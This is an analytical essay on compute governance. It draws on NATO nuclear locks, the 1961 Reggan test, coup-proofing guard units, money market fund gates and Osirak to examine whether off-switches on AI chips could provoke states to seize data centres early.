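A better explanation for the waiting period is that the locks took nothing away from a host government that meant to keep to the agreement. Allied pilots were not allowed to use the bombs until the president released them, and the Americans would then supply the code.

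The Americans could also disable or remove the weapons, which lowered a thief's chances with or without a lock. But with one sentry on duty, they might not have acted in time.

Even without locks, seizing the weapons would probably have been a bad idea for allied governments. The United States supplied 90% of Turkey's military equipment in the early 1970s, according to the Department of Defense's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*. A Turkish government that seized a few bombs would have risked losing its main protector. In the worked example, seizure was worth 36 before the lock arrived. If that value had been negative, announcing a lock could not have provoked seizure. Coup plotters might have had less to lose, but the Turkish officers of 1960 took power without a nuclear weapon.

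The absence of early seizures is therefore weak evidence that announcing a lock is safe. Kennedy's order was also secret, so the hosts may not have known that locks were coming. An abandoned plan to seize the weapons might also never have become public.

In a November 1972 paper reproduced in the Pentagon's custody history, State and Defense Department officials considered whether to withdraw American bombs from an Asian ally, whose name censors have deleted. The defence secretary had already ordered that all the bombs there be fitted with locks by the end of the year. The officials described the locks as additional protection and thought an attempt at seizure unlikely.

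They were more worried about withdrawal. They thought the ally could adapt with 12 to 18 months' notice, while a sudden removal would shake it severely. But they warned that "advance notice could increase the danger" of action to stop the weapons from leaving. A lock would leave the bombs in place, but a withdrawal would take away a sign of American support that the ally valued. The deleted passages may contain fears about the locks too, but the remaining text suggests that a host is more likely to resist losing something it already enjoys.

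Removing weapons can prompt people to try to seize them, even without a long warning. Sokolski mentions that when the Soviet empire collapsed, a Russian crowd came under fire as it tried to rush a plane taking nuclear weapons to a safer place.

### Greece and Turkey in 1974

In July 1974 the United States had nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey, two allies that were close to war with each other. On 15 July Greece's military government organised a coup in Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, assured the British foreign secretary that the weapons in both countries "had been secured". He could have meant anything from adding guards to moving the warheads out of reach. The Pentagon's custody history records that all weapons left one location on 18 July 1974, but censors deleted its name, and nothing in the text connects it with Greece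 or Turkey.

At least some weapons stayed in Turkey. Congress cut off military aid over the invasion, and in 1975 the Turkish government began closing American bases. At a White House meeting that August, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reported that a couple of Turks had "wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites. To avoid a "nasty incident", Defense Secretary James Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government there had been some mistake and then getting the weapons out. This would have given Turkey almost no time to react, avoiding the danger of advance notice described in the 1972 paper. However, the United States still had about 50 bombs at Incirlik air base in Turkey in 2019.

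### The test in the Sahara

The French nuclear device in Algeria was protected mainly by the desert around it. On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals who opposed Algerian independence began a coup in Algiers. By morning they held the city and could count on about 25,000 troops. About 1,000 miles to the south, at Reggan in the Sahara, scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test, which they had postponed to 1 May because the device was not ready. By 23 April at the latest, the government in Paris had ordered them to fire the device on the 24th or as soon as possible afterwards. It exploded shortly after 6 a.m. on 25 April.

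A 1968 article by Donald Brennan spread the story that France had set off the device to keep it from the rebels. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins later dismissed this after talking to French officials. Tertrais compared the surviving testimony and found neither version accurate.

There is good evidence that people at the site feared losing the device. General Maurice Challe, the leader of the coup, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, and asked him not to detonate the device. "Keep it for us, it will always be useful," he said, according to the physicist Yves Rocard. The commander of French forces in the Sahara then joined the rebels and ordered the units there to obey Challe. The head of the technical team worried that the rebels would use the device as a bargaining chip. Some soldiers at the base sympathised with the coup, and the base commander kept the armoured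 units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. When the device was due to move to its tower, a heavily guarded convoy set off empty while, by one account, an engineer drove the nuclear core there in his Citroën 2CV.

The low yield also suggests haste. The explosion released the equivalent of 0.7 to 1.2 kilotons of TNT, while the scientists had expected 6 to 18. Pierre Billaud, the senior scientist at the site, blamed the heat and sandy winds for upsetting the timing of the neutrons that start the chain reaction. He said that in normal circumstances they would have postponed the test.

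Other evidence suggests that President de Gaulle had a different motive. Three men who had been close to him recalled that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. Tertrais argues that if de Gaulle had feared that the device would be captured, he would have ordered it destroyed at once. Instead the test took place three days later, at dawn, the usual hour, with a military exercise that the army had planned since February. The rising heat, which threatened the measuring instruments, was another reason not to wait until May.

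There is also no sign that the generals planned to capture the device. They would have had to fly perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 men to Reggan when they needed their most reliable regiments to hold the coastal cities. They could not easily have used the device as a weapon either, because a machine in the test tower, some 50 kilometres from the stores, was to assemble it. But they could have threatened to set it off in the tower, or simply announced that they had the bomb.

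Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle brought the test forward to display his authority, and that Thiry decided to fire on the 25th despite the wind partly for fear of capture. These different motives make sense because de Gaulle expected the coup to last no more than three days, while Thiry had soldiers of doubtful loyalty close to the device.

### When the guardian has to use it or lose it

The generals in Algiers had given up at about two in the morning on 25 April, four hours before the explosion. The base cut its communications with Algiers an hour later, and nobody at the base knew that the coup was over. If Thiry had waited another day, he would not have had to fear the rebels and could have tested the device in better weather.

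His dilemma shows that use-it-or-lose-it pressure can fall on the guardian of a weapon as well as on someone who wants to seize it. Let the value of a proper test be 1, that of a rushed test *f*, and the harm from a capture *K*. If *p* is the chance that waiting leads to a capture, the guardian does better to fire at once when

*p* > (1 − *f*) / (1 + *K*).

A guardian who can still gain something from testing the device should act on weaker evidence that it will be captured than one who can only destroy it. Suppose a rushed test is worth 30% as much as a proper one, and a capture would do three times as much harm as a proper test does good. The guardian should then fire the device if the chance of capture is above 17.5%. If he could only destroy it, he should wait until the chance exceeded 25%.

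A coded lock would have reduced this pressure by making a capture less harmful, because Paris would have had time to recover the device before the rebels could use it. If that cut *K* from 3 to 1, Thiry could have waited until the risk of capture reached 35%. But a lock reduces the pressure only on a guardian who can tolerate losing possession for a while. A foreign leader whose off switch will stop working once soldiers take over a data centre is closer to Thiry's position without a lock.

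The guardian may also be unsure whom to obey. By several accounts Thiry hesitated for a day, and he gave Challe a deliberately vague answer. The base took its orders for the tests from Paris, but the Sahara command was responsible for its defence and public order. When the regional commander changed sides, the base received opposite instructions from the two chains of command. A company running a national data centre could face the same problem in a coup, and a key that works on the government's order is little help if two groups claim to be the government.

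France kept testing after the coup, under an agreement that let it keep its Saharan sites for five years after Algerian independence. According to Jadaliyya, 11 of its 13 underground explosions there came after independence in July 1962. Tertrais suggests that the Algerian government might have tried to seize a device as a bargaining tool in a quarrel with Paris. The government did not try, even though it knew when the French would have to leave. But each test destroyed the device, so there may seldom have been much to seize.

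### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

A warhead can be used only once, and a thief can only bargain with it until someone opens the lock. Seized chips, by contrast, produce output every hour they run. Suppose other states need 30 days to end a seizure and the lock holds for 20. A thief who took a warhead has a usable bomb for the last ten days, so the lock has failed. If he took a data centre instead, he gets ten days of computing rather than 30, so the lock has still prevented two thirds of the gain. Even a weak lock on chips is therefore worth having if introducing it does not provoke an earlier seizure.

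But an earlier seizure is also more tempting with chips than with bombs, because a thief who gives a bomb back after a week keeps nothing from it. Someone who takes a data centre a week before the lock closes can use it for that week and keep a copy of any model trained in that time, even if the lock then works perfectly.

The hosts of American warheads also had no everyday use for them, so NATO's locks took nothing useful away from an honest host. A country with a large data centre would run it all day for its companies, hospitals and armed forces, and an off switch would threaten all of that. The switch would be as harmless to an honest host as NATO's locks only if it left ordinary work alone and blocked, for example, just the largest training runs.

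The other keyholders also could not fly a data centre out overnight, as the Americans hoped to do with their bombs in Turkey. They would have to switch it off or destroy it in place. The project's own staff could delete the model and keep a copy abroad, which would protect their work but leave the chips to whoever seized the site. If they wanted results before they lost the chips, they might rush a training run and skip the safety tests, much as Thiry fired his device in bad weather.

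## New guard units and the coup attempts that follow them

NATO's coded locks were meant to slow down anyone who took an American warhead. Many rulers build a comparable obstacle against their own armies by creating presidential guards, militarised police or militias, which soldiers attempting a coup have to defeat or win over before they can govern. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a Hamilton College interview, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that such a force must answer to the regime outside the military chain of command and have access to the centres of power that coups target.

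A guard like this is a delay safeguard. The army is usually bigger and could eventually beat it, but a coup that takes two days instead of two hours gives loyal units time to arrive and waverers time to reconsider. The guard protects the ruler from a faction but does nothing to stop him from seizing power himself, because he commands the guard.

### Success, frequency and the year after

To find out whether guards work, De Bruin used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, as she describes in *6+1 Questions* (2021). Her data cover security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. They include who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed, which helped her judge which forces could oppose the army. She included rulers who fell as well as those who stayed in power. Many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who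 counterbalanced and survived, which can't show whether the guards kept them in power.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book. But De Bruin (2018) also found that rulers who counterbalance do not face fewer attempts than those who don't, and that the odds of an attempt rise by a statistically significant amount in the year after a ruler creates a new force.

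De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to see how guard units affect whether coups succeed. Dividing the military might make it harder to conspire, because commanders of separate forces seldom meet and would attract suspicion if they did. She found stronger evidence for another explanation, that the guards fight back. Plotters cannot credibly promise to keep a force that the ousted ruler might use to return, so its members expect to lose their positions if the coup succeeds. This commitment problem helps the ruler by giving the guards a reason to resist.

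A ruler cannot credibly promise his generals that a new guard unit will stay small, so they have a motive to attempt a coup while it is still weak.

In the worked example of seizing or waiting, a strong enough lock ends attempts once it is in force. De Bruin's finding on the frequency of coup attempts doesn't fit that. Perhaps most guards lower the odds of success, but not enough to make a coup not worth attempting, or perhaps angry officers don't calculate so carefully.

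Her comparison of success rates also covers only the coups that soldiers attempted. If a new guard frightens officers into attempting a coup before they are ready, their haste may explain some of the failures that the guard seems to have caused.

Guard units can also make a coup bloodier. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes civil war more likely. She contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war.

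### Ghana before the coup of 1966

When Ghana became independent in March 1957, its army had 209 British officers and 29 Ghanaian ones. The country's leader, Kwame Nkrumah, saw the British as a protection against coups, since joining a revolt would have caused political trouble for Britain. Because this safeguard was already in place, it threatened nobody's existing position. But British commanders embarrassed Nkrumah, who wanted to lead the liberation of Africa, and in September 1961 he replaced them with Ghanaians. Baynham (1985) argues in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* that Nkrumah could no longer count on his officers after that and looked for another way to control them.

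The President's Own Guard Regiment had existed since October 1960, when it was a largely ceremonial unit under army command. According to Africa Report (1966), the British chief of defence staff had used it to give soldiers a rest from duty in the Congo and to find posts for men too old for the field.

In August 1962 an attacker threw a grenade at Nkrumah in the village of Kulungugu and wounded him. Nkrumah ordered a second battalion for his guard and early in 1963 placed the guard under a new National Security Service run from his own office. Soviet advisers helped train the guard, and it received Soviet rifles, armoured cars and artillery. In July 1965 Nkrumah formally removed it from army command.

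Senior officers knew that Nkrumah was separating the guard from the army. The guard's commander had told the chief of defence staff, Stephen Otu, that he took his orders directly from the president, and Otu had protested that an army cannot have two chains of command. On 28 July 1965 Nkrumah dismissed Otu and his deputy, Joseph Ankrah. Ankrah later said that they had lost their posts for opposing the separation.

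By February 1966 officers had also heard of outline plans to expand the guard to between three and five battalions. The guard then had about 1,200 men, less than a tenth of the army's strength, and only two companies of its second battalion existed. Expanding to five battalions would have made it a much larger part of the army, which had nine battalions in total, including the guard's.

On 24 February, while Nkrumah was in China, the army and the police overthrew him. According to Keesing's Record of World Events' *Initial Measures of New Regime* (1966), troops attacked about 200 guards at his fortified residence in Accra, and many of the guards surrendered. Africa Report described the guard as the only counterweight that put up armed resistance. The police might once have been another, but Nkrumah had jailed eight senior policemen and eventually disarmed the force after a constable shot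 at him in January 1964.

Baynham concludes that the plotters struck shortly before the new security apparatus was likely to become effective. That may overstate how close it was, since it had formed only two companies of its second battalion in three and a half years. But the officers were reacting to what they expected the guard to become.

### What the plotters gave as their reasons

Ankrah, whom the plotters made head of the new government, spoke of maladministration and economic chaos, and accused Nkrumah of building a "private army" in breach of the constitution. Emmanuel Kotoka, who led the coup, said that Nkrumah had wanted to send the army to fight in Rhodesia. Major Akwasi Afrifa, its chief planner, said in a statement quoted in Kawa's *The first Ghana coup, 1966* that the aim was to restore freedom and create the conditions for democracy.

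In less lofty parts of his memoir, Afrifa complained that many regular soldiers lacked clothing and equipment by December 1965, and that they knew the guard was receiving "kingly treatment". According to EAUMF's *Dr. Kwame Nkrumah overthrown as President of the Republic of Ghana*, he blamed the coup above all on the forced retirement of the army's most senior officers. Another participant, who had commanded a battalion, told Baynham in 1974 that the guard was "an empire within an empire".

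The coup leaders all spoke after they had won, when they had reason to play down their professional grievances if they wanted to look like liberators. Their complaints about the guard therefore deserve some weight, though it was also convenient for them to accuse a deposed president of having a private army.

Ruth First thought that the army acted largely, if not entirely, to protect itself from the guard. Dowse, in *Military Police Rule*, attributes the coup to fear that the guard would displace regular units and to resentment of Nkrumah's interference in promotions and in the Congo operation, both made worse by the belief that the economy was collapsing. He doubts that a shortage of money was the main motive, because Ghana's forces were neither badly paid nor poorly equipped by African standards. Baynham also ranks the fear of being eliminated above every other motive. But Nkrumah had given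 the officers other reasons to act, including spies in their messes and a directive to enrol their men in his party, so they might have staged the coup even if he had left the guard alone.

### Did the guards cause the attempts?

Nkrumah feared a coup before he built up the guard. In 1958 the authorities had arrested an army captain over an alleged plot to kill him, and Nkrumah enlarged the guard in response to Kulungugu. Rulers in many other countries must have created guards for similar reasons, so some of the attempts that follow new units would have happened anyway.

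De Bruin argues that new counterweights provoke coup attempts but, according to The Strategy Bridge, concedes in her book that her data cannot show this to be a better explanation than the danger the ruler already faced. She did check whether the army's strength might explain the effect of counterbalancing on coup success, and found that strength correlated only weakly with both successful coups and counterbalancing.

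Her results for different kinds of force partly test whether the danger a ruler already faced explains the coup attempts. If it explained all of them, each kind of force should be followed by more attempts. New militias and intelligence services raise the risk of an attempt in the following year, but presidential guards and militarised police show no significant relationship with it. However, the most frightened rulers may prefer militias and intelligence services, and dividing an already small number of attempts by type of force makes a real effect easier to miss.

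Ghana does not fit neatly into these categories. Nkrumah's best-known counterweight was a presidential guard, a type of unit that shows no significant effect, but he had also expanded his intelligence services. Whether a coup falls within the one-year window also depends on the starting date. There was no coup in the year after the guard was created in 1960, but there was one within seven months of its separation from the army in July 1965. A one-year window that starts at a unit's creation can miss the danger if the unit takes five years to grow.

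De Bruin also compares four rulers who created new forces. The rulers of Ghana and Mali, who created a presidential guard and a popular militia respectively, were overthrown in coups, while those of Sierra Leone and Cuba set up paramilitary police and kept power in the years she studied. This suggests that officers resent some forces less than others, but the countries differed in many other ways. Fidel Castro's army, for example, had just won a revolution under his command. Baynham adds cases in Algeria, Congo-Brazzaville and Peru where regular soldiers moved against a rival force. He chose cases in which the army had acted, so they show that the motive exists but not how common it is.

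Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster suggest in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects* that rulers also copy what similar countries do. A guard created to copy other countries, rather than out of fear of a coup, would be a better test of whether new guards provoke coup attempts. But the study's peer countries are those with similar coup risks or coup histories, so copying is hard to separate from a response to coup risk. Jerg Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and he considers this consistent with De Bruin's findings. He would like to see whether her result on coup success holds with older measures of counterbalancing.

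*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines the period after a failed coup to explain how dictators manage to counterbalance when the army may retaliate. That could be a safer time to create a guard, because the most dangerous officers may be in prison and the rest may be afraid to object. President Erdoğan, for example, purged the Turkish military after the failed coup of 2016. If rulers wait for such moments, the average danger in De Bruin's data understates the danger of creating a guard at a random time.

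### The price of installing a guard

To decide whether a guard is worth having, a ruler needs to weigh the years spent building it against the years it is established. In a hypothetical case, he faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. An established guard leaves the number of attempts unchanged but cuts the success rate to 30%. While the guard is new, attempts are twice as likely and it is too weak to stop them.

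| | Chance of an attempt in a year | Share that succeed | Chance of losing power in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| New guard, still weak | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| Established guard | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |

Each year spent building a guard adds two percentage points to the ruler's risk of a coup attempt, and each later year subtracts 0.8. If the guard is ready after one year, he needs another two and a half years to offset the added risk. If it takes five years, he needs another twelve and a half. Ghana's guard was still unfinished after five years. A guard that could fight well from its first day would add only 0.4 points in its first year, which the next six months would offset.

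Reverse causation changes this calculation. If the ruler created the guard in a bad year, when the chance of an attempt would have been 6% without it, the guard adds only one percentage point to the risk in the first year. The benefit of an established guard stays the same, so it offsets that added risk in 15 months.

A study that combines new and old guard units could find that they have little effect on the number of successful coups, even if guard units are dangerous at first and useful for decades afterwards. Studying only rulers who have had guards for a long time could make guards look safer than they are, because it leaves out the rulers who fell while building theirs.

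An army exists before anyone creates a guard to restrain it, so its officers always have an established position to defend. The host of a data centre has no such position if its chips arrive with working off switches. But keyholders who add switches to a data centre that is already running threaten the host's established position, as Nkrumah's guard threatened the army's.

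## Withdrawal limits that set off runs on money market funds

De Bruin could not fully separate the effect of a new guard unit from the effect of the danger that led the ruler to create it. American money market funds allow a cleaner test because a regulator imposed the same delay rule on a whole class of funds years before a crisis. Each fund also published daily how close it was to the point where the rule could apply.

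A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it out for short periods. Like a bank account, it earns investors a little interest and lets them withdraw whenever they like. Prime funds lend mainly to companies and banks by buying their short-term debt, which is usually safe but can be hard to sell before it is due. If many investors withdraw at once, the fund may have to sell this debt cheaply, and the investors who stay bear the loss. Investors who expect others to leave therefore have a reason to leave first, and when enough of them do, the fund suffers a run. In September 2008 one prime fund lost money on its loans to the bank Lehman Brothers, and investors pulled about 30% of their money out of institutional prime funds (those for companies and other large investors) in roughly two weeks.

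### The rule of 2014

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these funds. After 2008 it required them to hold at least 30% of their assets in "weekly liquid assets", which would turn into cash within a week. In July 2014 it gave fund boards a new tool to slow runs (SEC, 2014). If a fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30%, its board could charge a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals. It could also suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days in any 90-day period, which was called a "gate". Below 10%, the fund had to charge a 1% fee unless its board decided otherwise. Funds that lent only to the government were exempt unless they chose to join.

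The SEC wanted gates to give frightened investors time to calm down. The standard model of bank runs supported the idea, because in that model a bank removes the reason to panic by limiting withdrawals to its available cash. But the rule also required each fund to publish its weekly liquid assets every day, so investors could see when it was nearing the level that allowed a gate. Two of the five commissioners voted against the reform, including Kara Stein, who warned that investors would rush to get out as a gate became more likely, and that a run on one fund could spread to the rest.

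### Why investors leave before the gate closes

Three months before the vote, *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014) showed how a gate could cause a run that would not otherwise happen. Illustrative numbers make the model easier to follow.

A hundred investors each put a dollar into a fund. Twenty will need their money on Monday, 40 on Tuesday and 40 on Wednesday, but the other 80 don't learn which day is theirs until Tuesday. The fund keeps $60 in cash and lends $40 until Wednesday. On Monday, 30% of the investors learn that the loans have become risky and will repay either $1.05 or 95 cents on the dollar, but they won't find out which until Tuesday. Loans sold early fetch only 80 cents on the dollar.

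Without a gate, these informed investors lose nothing by waiting until Tuesday. If the news is bad, the 12 of them who do not need their money until Wednesday will withdraw anyway, along with the 40 who need it on Tuesday. The fund then owes $52 and has $40 in cash, so it sells $15 of loans for $12 and pays everyone who asked. With a gate, the fund stops paying when its cash runs out.

| If the news on Tuesday is bad | No gate | Gate |
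|---|---|---|
| Investors who ask for their money | 52 | 52 |
| Investors paid in full on Tuesday | 52 | 40 |
| Loans sold early | $15 | None |
| What each remaining investor gets on Wednesday | About 85 cents | 95 cents |

An informed investor who waits now has a 23% chance of getting stuck behind the gate if the news is bad. Let *p* be the chance of good news, *G* what the investor expects to gain by staying if the news is good, and *L* what the investor expects to lose at the gate if it is bad. Leaving on Monday is better when

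(1 − *p*)*L* > *pG*.

Without a gate, *L* is zero and nobody leaves early. With a gate, *L* and *G* are both about 2.4% of the investor's money if investors who need cash on Tuesday value money that arrives late 10% less. The informed investors therefore leave on Monday if they think bad news is slightly more likely than good. They all get paid, because Monday's withdrawals total $44 and the fund has $60.

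Their departure leaves $16 for the 28 uninformed investors who need cash on Tuesday. The fund is now $12 short even if the loans turn out well. If the informed investors had stayed, it would have had no shortage in that case.

The fund might want to promise never to close the gate, but investors would not believe it, which is the commitment problem again. If the news on Tuesday was bad, closing the gate would serve the fund's investors better as a group. Staying open would mean selling loans for 80 cents that would repay 95 the next day, which would hurt the investors who had not heard the news. Cipriani and colleagues add that a fund acting for its own investors would ignore the damage to other funds, whose investors might start to wonder about their own holdings. A fee of any size can also set off an early run if the news is bad enough.

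The argument holds only if there are few enough informed investors for the fund to pay them all on Tuesday. If there were too many, waiting would be risky even without a gate. When Cipriani and colleagues repeated the argument on a New York Federal Reserve blog in August 2014, ICI, the funds' trade association, was unimpressed. Its *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees* called the argument an interesting theoretical insight and quoted the baseball player Yogi Berra on the difference between theory and practice.

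### The test of March 2020

The first serious crisis after the rule took effect in October 2016 came when Covid-19 reached the United States. Between 9 and 20 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, again about 30% of the funds' assets.

Paying such withdrawals out of liquid assets moves a fund towards the 30% threshold. If nothing else changes, a fund with 40% of its assets in weekly liquid assets reaches 30% after paying out about 14% of its total assets. At that fortnight's average pace of just under 3% a day, this would take about six business days. Investors could calculate this themselves. The asset manager BlackRock told clients that the published ratio had become an "amber flashing light".

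*Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li et al., 2021) compares daily flows at institutional prime funds during those two weeks with flows at the same funds in the month before. It relates each day's flows to the fund's weekly liquid assets two days earlier, the latest figure investors could have seen. In the ordinary month, this figure made no difference to flows. During the crisis, a fund with 6.5 percentage points less in weekly liquid assets, a typical gap between funds, lost an extra 0.9% of its assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow.

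The effect was stronger among funds closer to the threshold. At funds below 40%, a 6.5-point drop was associated with about 2% more in daily outflows than in normal times. That increase was a third larger than for the same drop at funds above 50%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they split the funds at the weekly median instead of at fixed levels.

Only one fund, run by Northern Trust, fell below the threshold. It dropped to 27%, charged no fee and closed no gate, continued to lose money, and decided in July to shut down. The study is about how investors behave as a fund approaches the threshold, and one case can't show how they usually behave once a board has the power to stop them from withdrawing.

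### Other reasons to run

The best evidence that investors were reacting to the possibility of a gate comes from Li and colleagues, who tested whether investors simply wanted to leave funds that were short of cash. They looked at daily liquid assets, which a fund can turn into cash overnight. Funds had to publish this figure too, but it had no connection to gates or fees. Investors worried about a cash shortage should have cared about it at least as much, yet it did not predict withdrawals, even among funds close to their legal minimum.

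The 2008 run provides another comparison because funds had no such gates then. A difference of one percentage point in weekly liquid assets was associated with 0.02 percentage points of extra daily outflow in that crisis, compared with 0.14 in 2020, and withdrawals did not speed up as funds approached 30%. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the gate from the effect of disclosure, because the measure did not officially exist in 2008 and investors had no published figure to watch. The researchers had to estimate it from weekly data.

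The 2014 reform had also ended the fixed one-dollar share price for institutional prime funds, which might have frightened investors. But prices barely moved (the lowest any of these funds reached was $0.998) and did not predict withdrawals. Holdings of long-term unsecured debt, or of debt from the non-financial companies that the pandemic hit hardest, did not predict withdrawals either. Funds with more sophisticated investors and funds affiliated with banks had larger withdrawals, but the effect of weekly liquid assets remained after accounting for this.

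Withdrawals use up liquid assets, so it is harder to show that low liquidity also causes withdrawals. Li and colleagues therefore looked at how much of the debt each fund held came due on each day of the crisis, a schedule set before the crisis began. Every dollar that came due raised weekly liquid assets by about 60 cents. Funds that gained liquidity through this timing had smaller withdrawals, so low liquidity was a cause of withdrawals as well as a result.

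These tests are good evidence that the 30% line affected which funds investors fled and how fast. They are weaker evidence that the whole run was larger than it would have been without gates. Institutional prime funds lost about the same share of their assets in 2008, when no such line existed, although the shocks were too different for that comparison to settle the matter. Retail prime funds, which belong to ordinary savers, had the same gates in 2020 and lost only about 11% in three weeks. A visible gate seems to drive withdrawals only when investors watch it closely and can't risk losing access to their cash.

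The end of the run fits the same explanation. On 23 March the Federal Reserve began lending to banks so they could buy debt from the funds. This let funds rebuild their liquid assets while paying investors. Daily flows at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points, and funds with the least liquidity recovered the most. Comparable dollar funds based abroad, which could not use the programme, recovered more slowly.

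### Taking the gate away

The SEC accepted this argument. Its *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) removed temporary gates because the possibility of one appeared to have encouraged withdrawals, even though no fund imposed a gate during the crisis. To stay above the 30% threshold for liquid assets, managers had also held on to the assets they were supposed to use in an emergency and sold longer-term debt in markets that had almost stopped working. One fund company told the SEC that cutting the link between the threshold and gates would free another 30% of a fund's assets for use in a crisis. The ICI, which had doubted the theory in 2014, now reported that the possibility of a gate had caused investors to redeem heavily.

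The fund company Federated Hermes and the Cato Institute, a think tank, wanted boards to keep a gate they could close at their discretion, with no published threshold. The SEC refused because it thought investors who did not know when a gate might close would still fear it, perhaps more. It kept only a permanent gate for funds that are shutting down, which a board may use when weekly liquid assets fall below 10%.

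In place of the old rule, institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in a day, so that the investors who withdraw that day pay the cost of doing so. Boards of all non-government funds may also charge a fee when they think it necessary. The SEC chose the new trigger because it is hard to predict. An investor who sees that a fund has 32% in liquid assets today can guess that it will fall below 30% tomorrow, but can learn little from yesterday's withdrawals about how much others will withdraw today. The SEC also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%, and funds face no penalty for using those assets in a crisis.

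### What a state facing a lock has in common with an investor

Suppose that twelve states hold equal shares of the world's locked chips, and that the locks close on all of them if more than a quarter of the chips leave the agreement. The first three states to leave keep their chips running, and the fourth sets off the lock. If two have already left, each remaining state can see that only one more can leave without setting off the lock. As in a fund, every departure brings the trigger closer and makes the next departure more attractive. A state that does not want to break the agreement may leave because it expects another state to do so.

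A single host with a data centre on its soil isn't racing others to get out, as a fund's investors are, but it may still know what the trigger is and see it getting closer. Chip permissions expire on a date that everyone knows, and army officers can watch a new guard unit grow. If keyholders announced that they would cut off a host once a published tampering score reached 30, a host with a score of 28 would know roughly how long it had left to act. It might also stop reporting accidental faults, much as fund managers stopped using their liquid assets.

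The largest difference is how much an early mover stands to lose. A company treasurer could move money from a prime fund to a government fund in an afternoon without penalty. In the example above, with a 30% chance of good news, a charge of one cent on the dollar for leaving on Monday would have made the informed investors wait. A government that seizes chips has to use force and may face sanctions, sabotage or war. It therefore needs a much stronger reason to act, and we can't predict how quickly it would move from the speed of the 2020 run. But a government also has more at stake, and one that feared permanent subjugation could accept losses that no treasurer would.

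A lock would also be easier to predict than the 5% trigger, because it depends on a few governments whose quarrels are public rather than on many investors deciding independently. Keyholders could keep their trigger secret, but a host would probably fear a secret off switch just as investors feared a discretionary gate. A milder penalty, such as slowing the chips by a tenth, might work better because the host would have less to lose by waiting.

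The keyholders could also copy the Federal Reserve by promising a host computing time elsewhere if its own chips locked by mistake. That would reduce the host's gain from acting early without weakening the lock against a seizure. However, the Federal Reserve can create as many dollars as a panic requires, while the keyholders would need spare data centres ready before the crisis. The host would also have to trust them to share.

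## Hidden capacity in Iraq after 1981 and in China's AI chip supply

Investors who feared a gate on withdrawals in March 2020 could move their cash to government funds, most of which had no gates. A state that fears a lock on its chips can similarly build or store compute that the lock does not cover. Iraq did this with its nuclear work after Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad in 1981. Chinese companies have had reason to do the same with AI chips since 2022, when the United States began restricting which chips they could buy.

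The air strike on Iraq was a much harsher way to delay a rival than a lock on compute, and export controls keep chips out of China instead of governing how it uses them. Both cases are still relevant to why a state would hide capacity and how much a determined buyer or builder can put beyond a rival's reach.

### A reactor with a foreign keyholder

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, Osirak. Iraq had asked for a different type, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year (Dan Reiter, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, 2005). Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian (Fields,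 *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*).

How much time the raid could have bought depends partly on how quickly Osirak would have produced a bomb's worth of plutonium. Reiter gives 5 kilograms as the requirement for the most sophisticated design, which may have been beyond Iraq's engineers. The estimates of the reactor's output differ by a factor of eight:

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
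|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

The US Congressional Research Service was the most doubtful and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make a single warhead. Iraq would also have had to get the plutonium past the French technicians at the site, who filed daily reports. Reiter notes that diverting enough for one weapon would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France supplied the fuel.

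France was therefore close to being a keyholder. It could not have taken the reactor away, but it could have stopped supplying fuel once it saw signs of weapons work. France lost this leverage over Iraq when Israel destroyed Osirak.

Historians disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons programme for the 1981 raid on Osirak to delay. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid triggered a covert programme that had not existed before. Fields quotes the article's description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter dates the ambition earlier, citing a memoir by the Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza, who wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Hamza is a disputed witness, and Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar. Even if Hamza's account is true, Saddam could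 have ordered a bomb without providing the people and money to build it.

### What Iraq did after the raid

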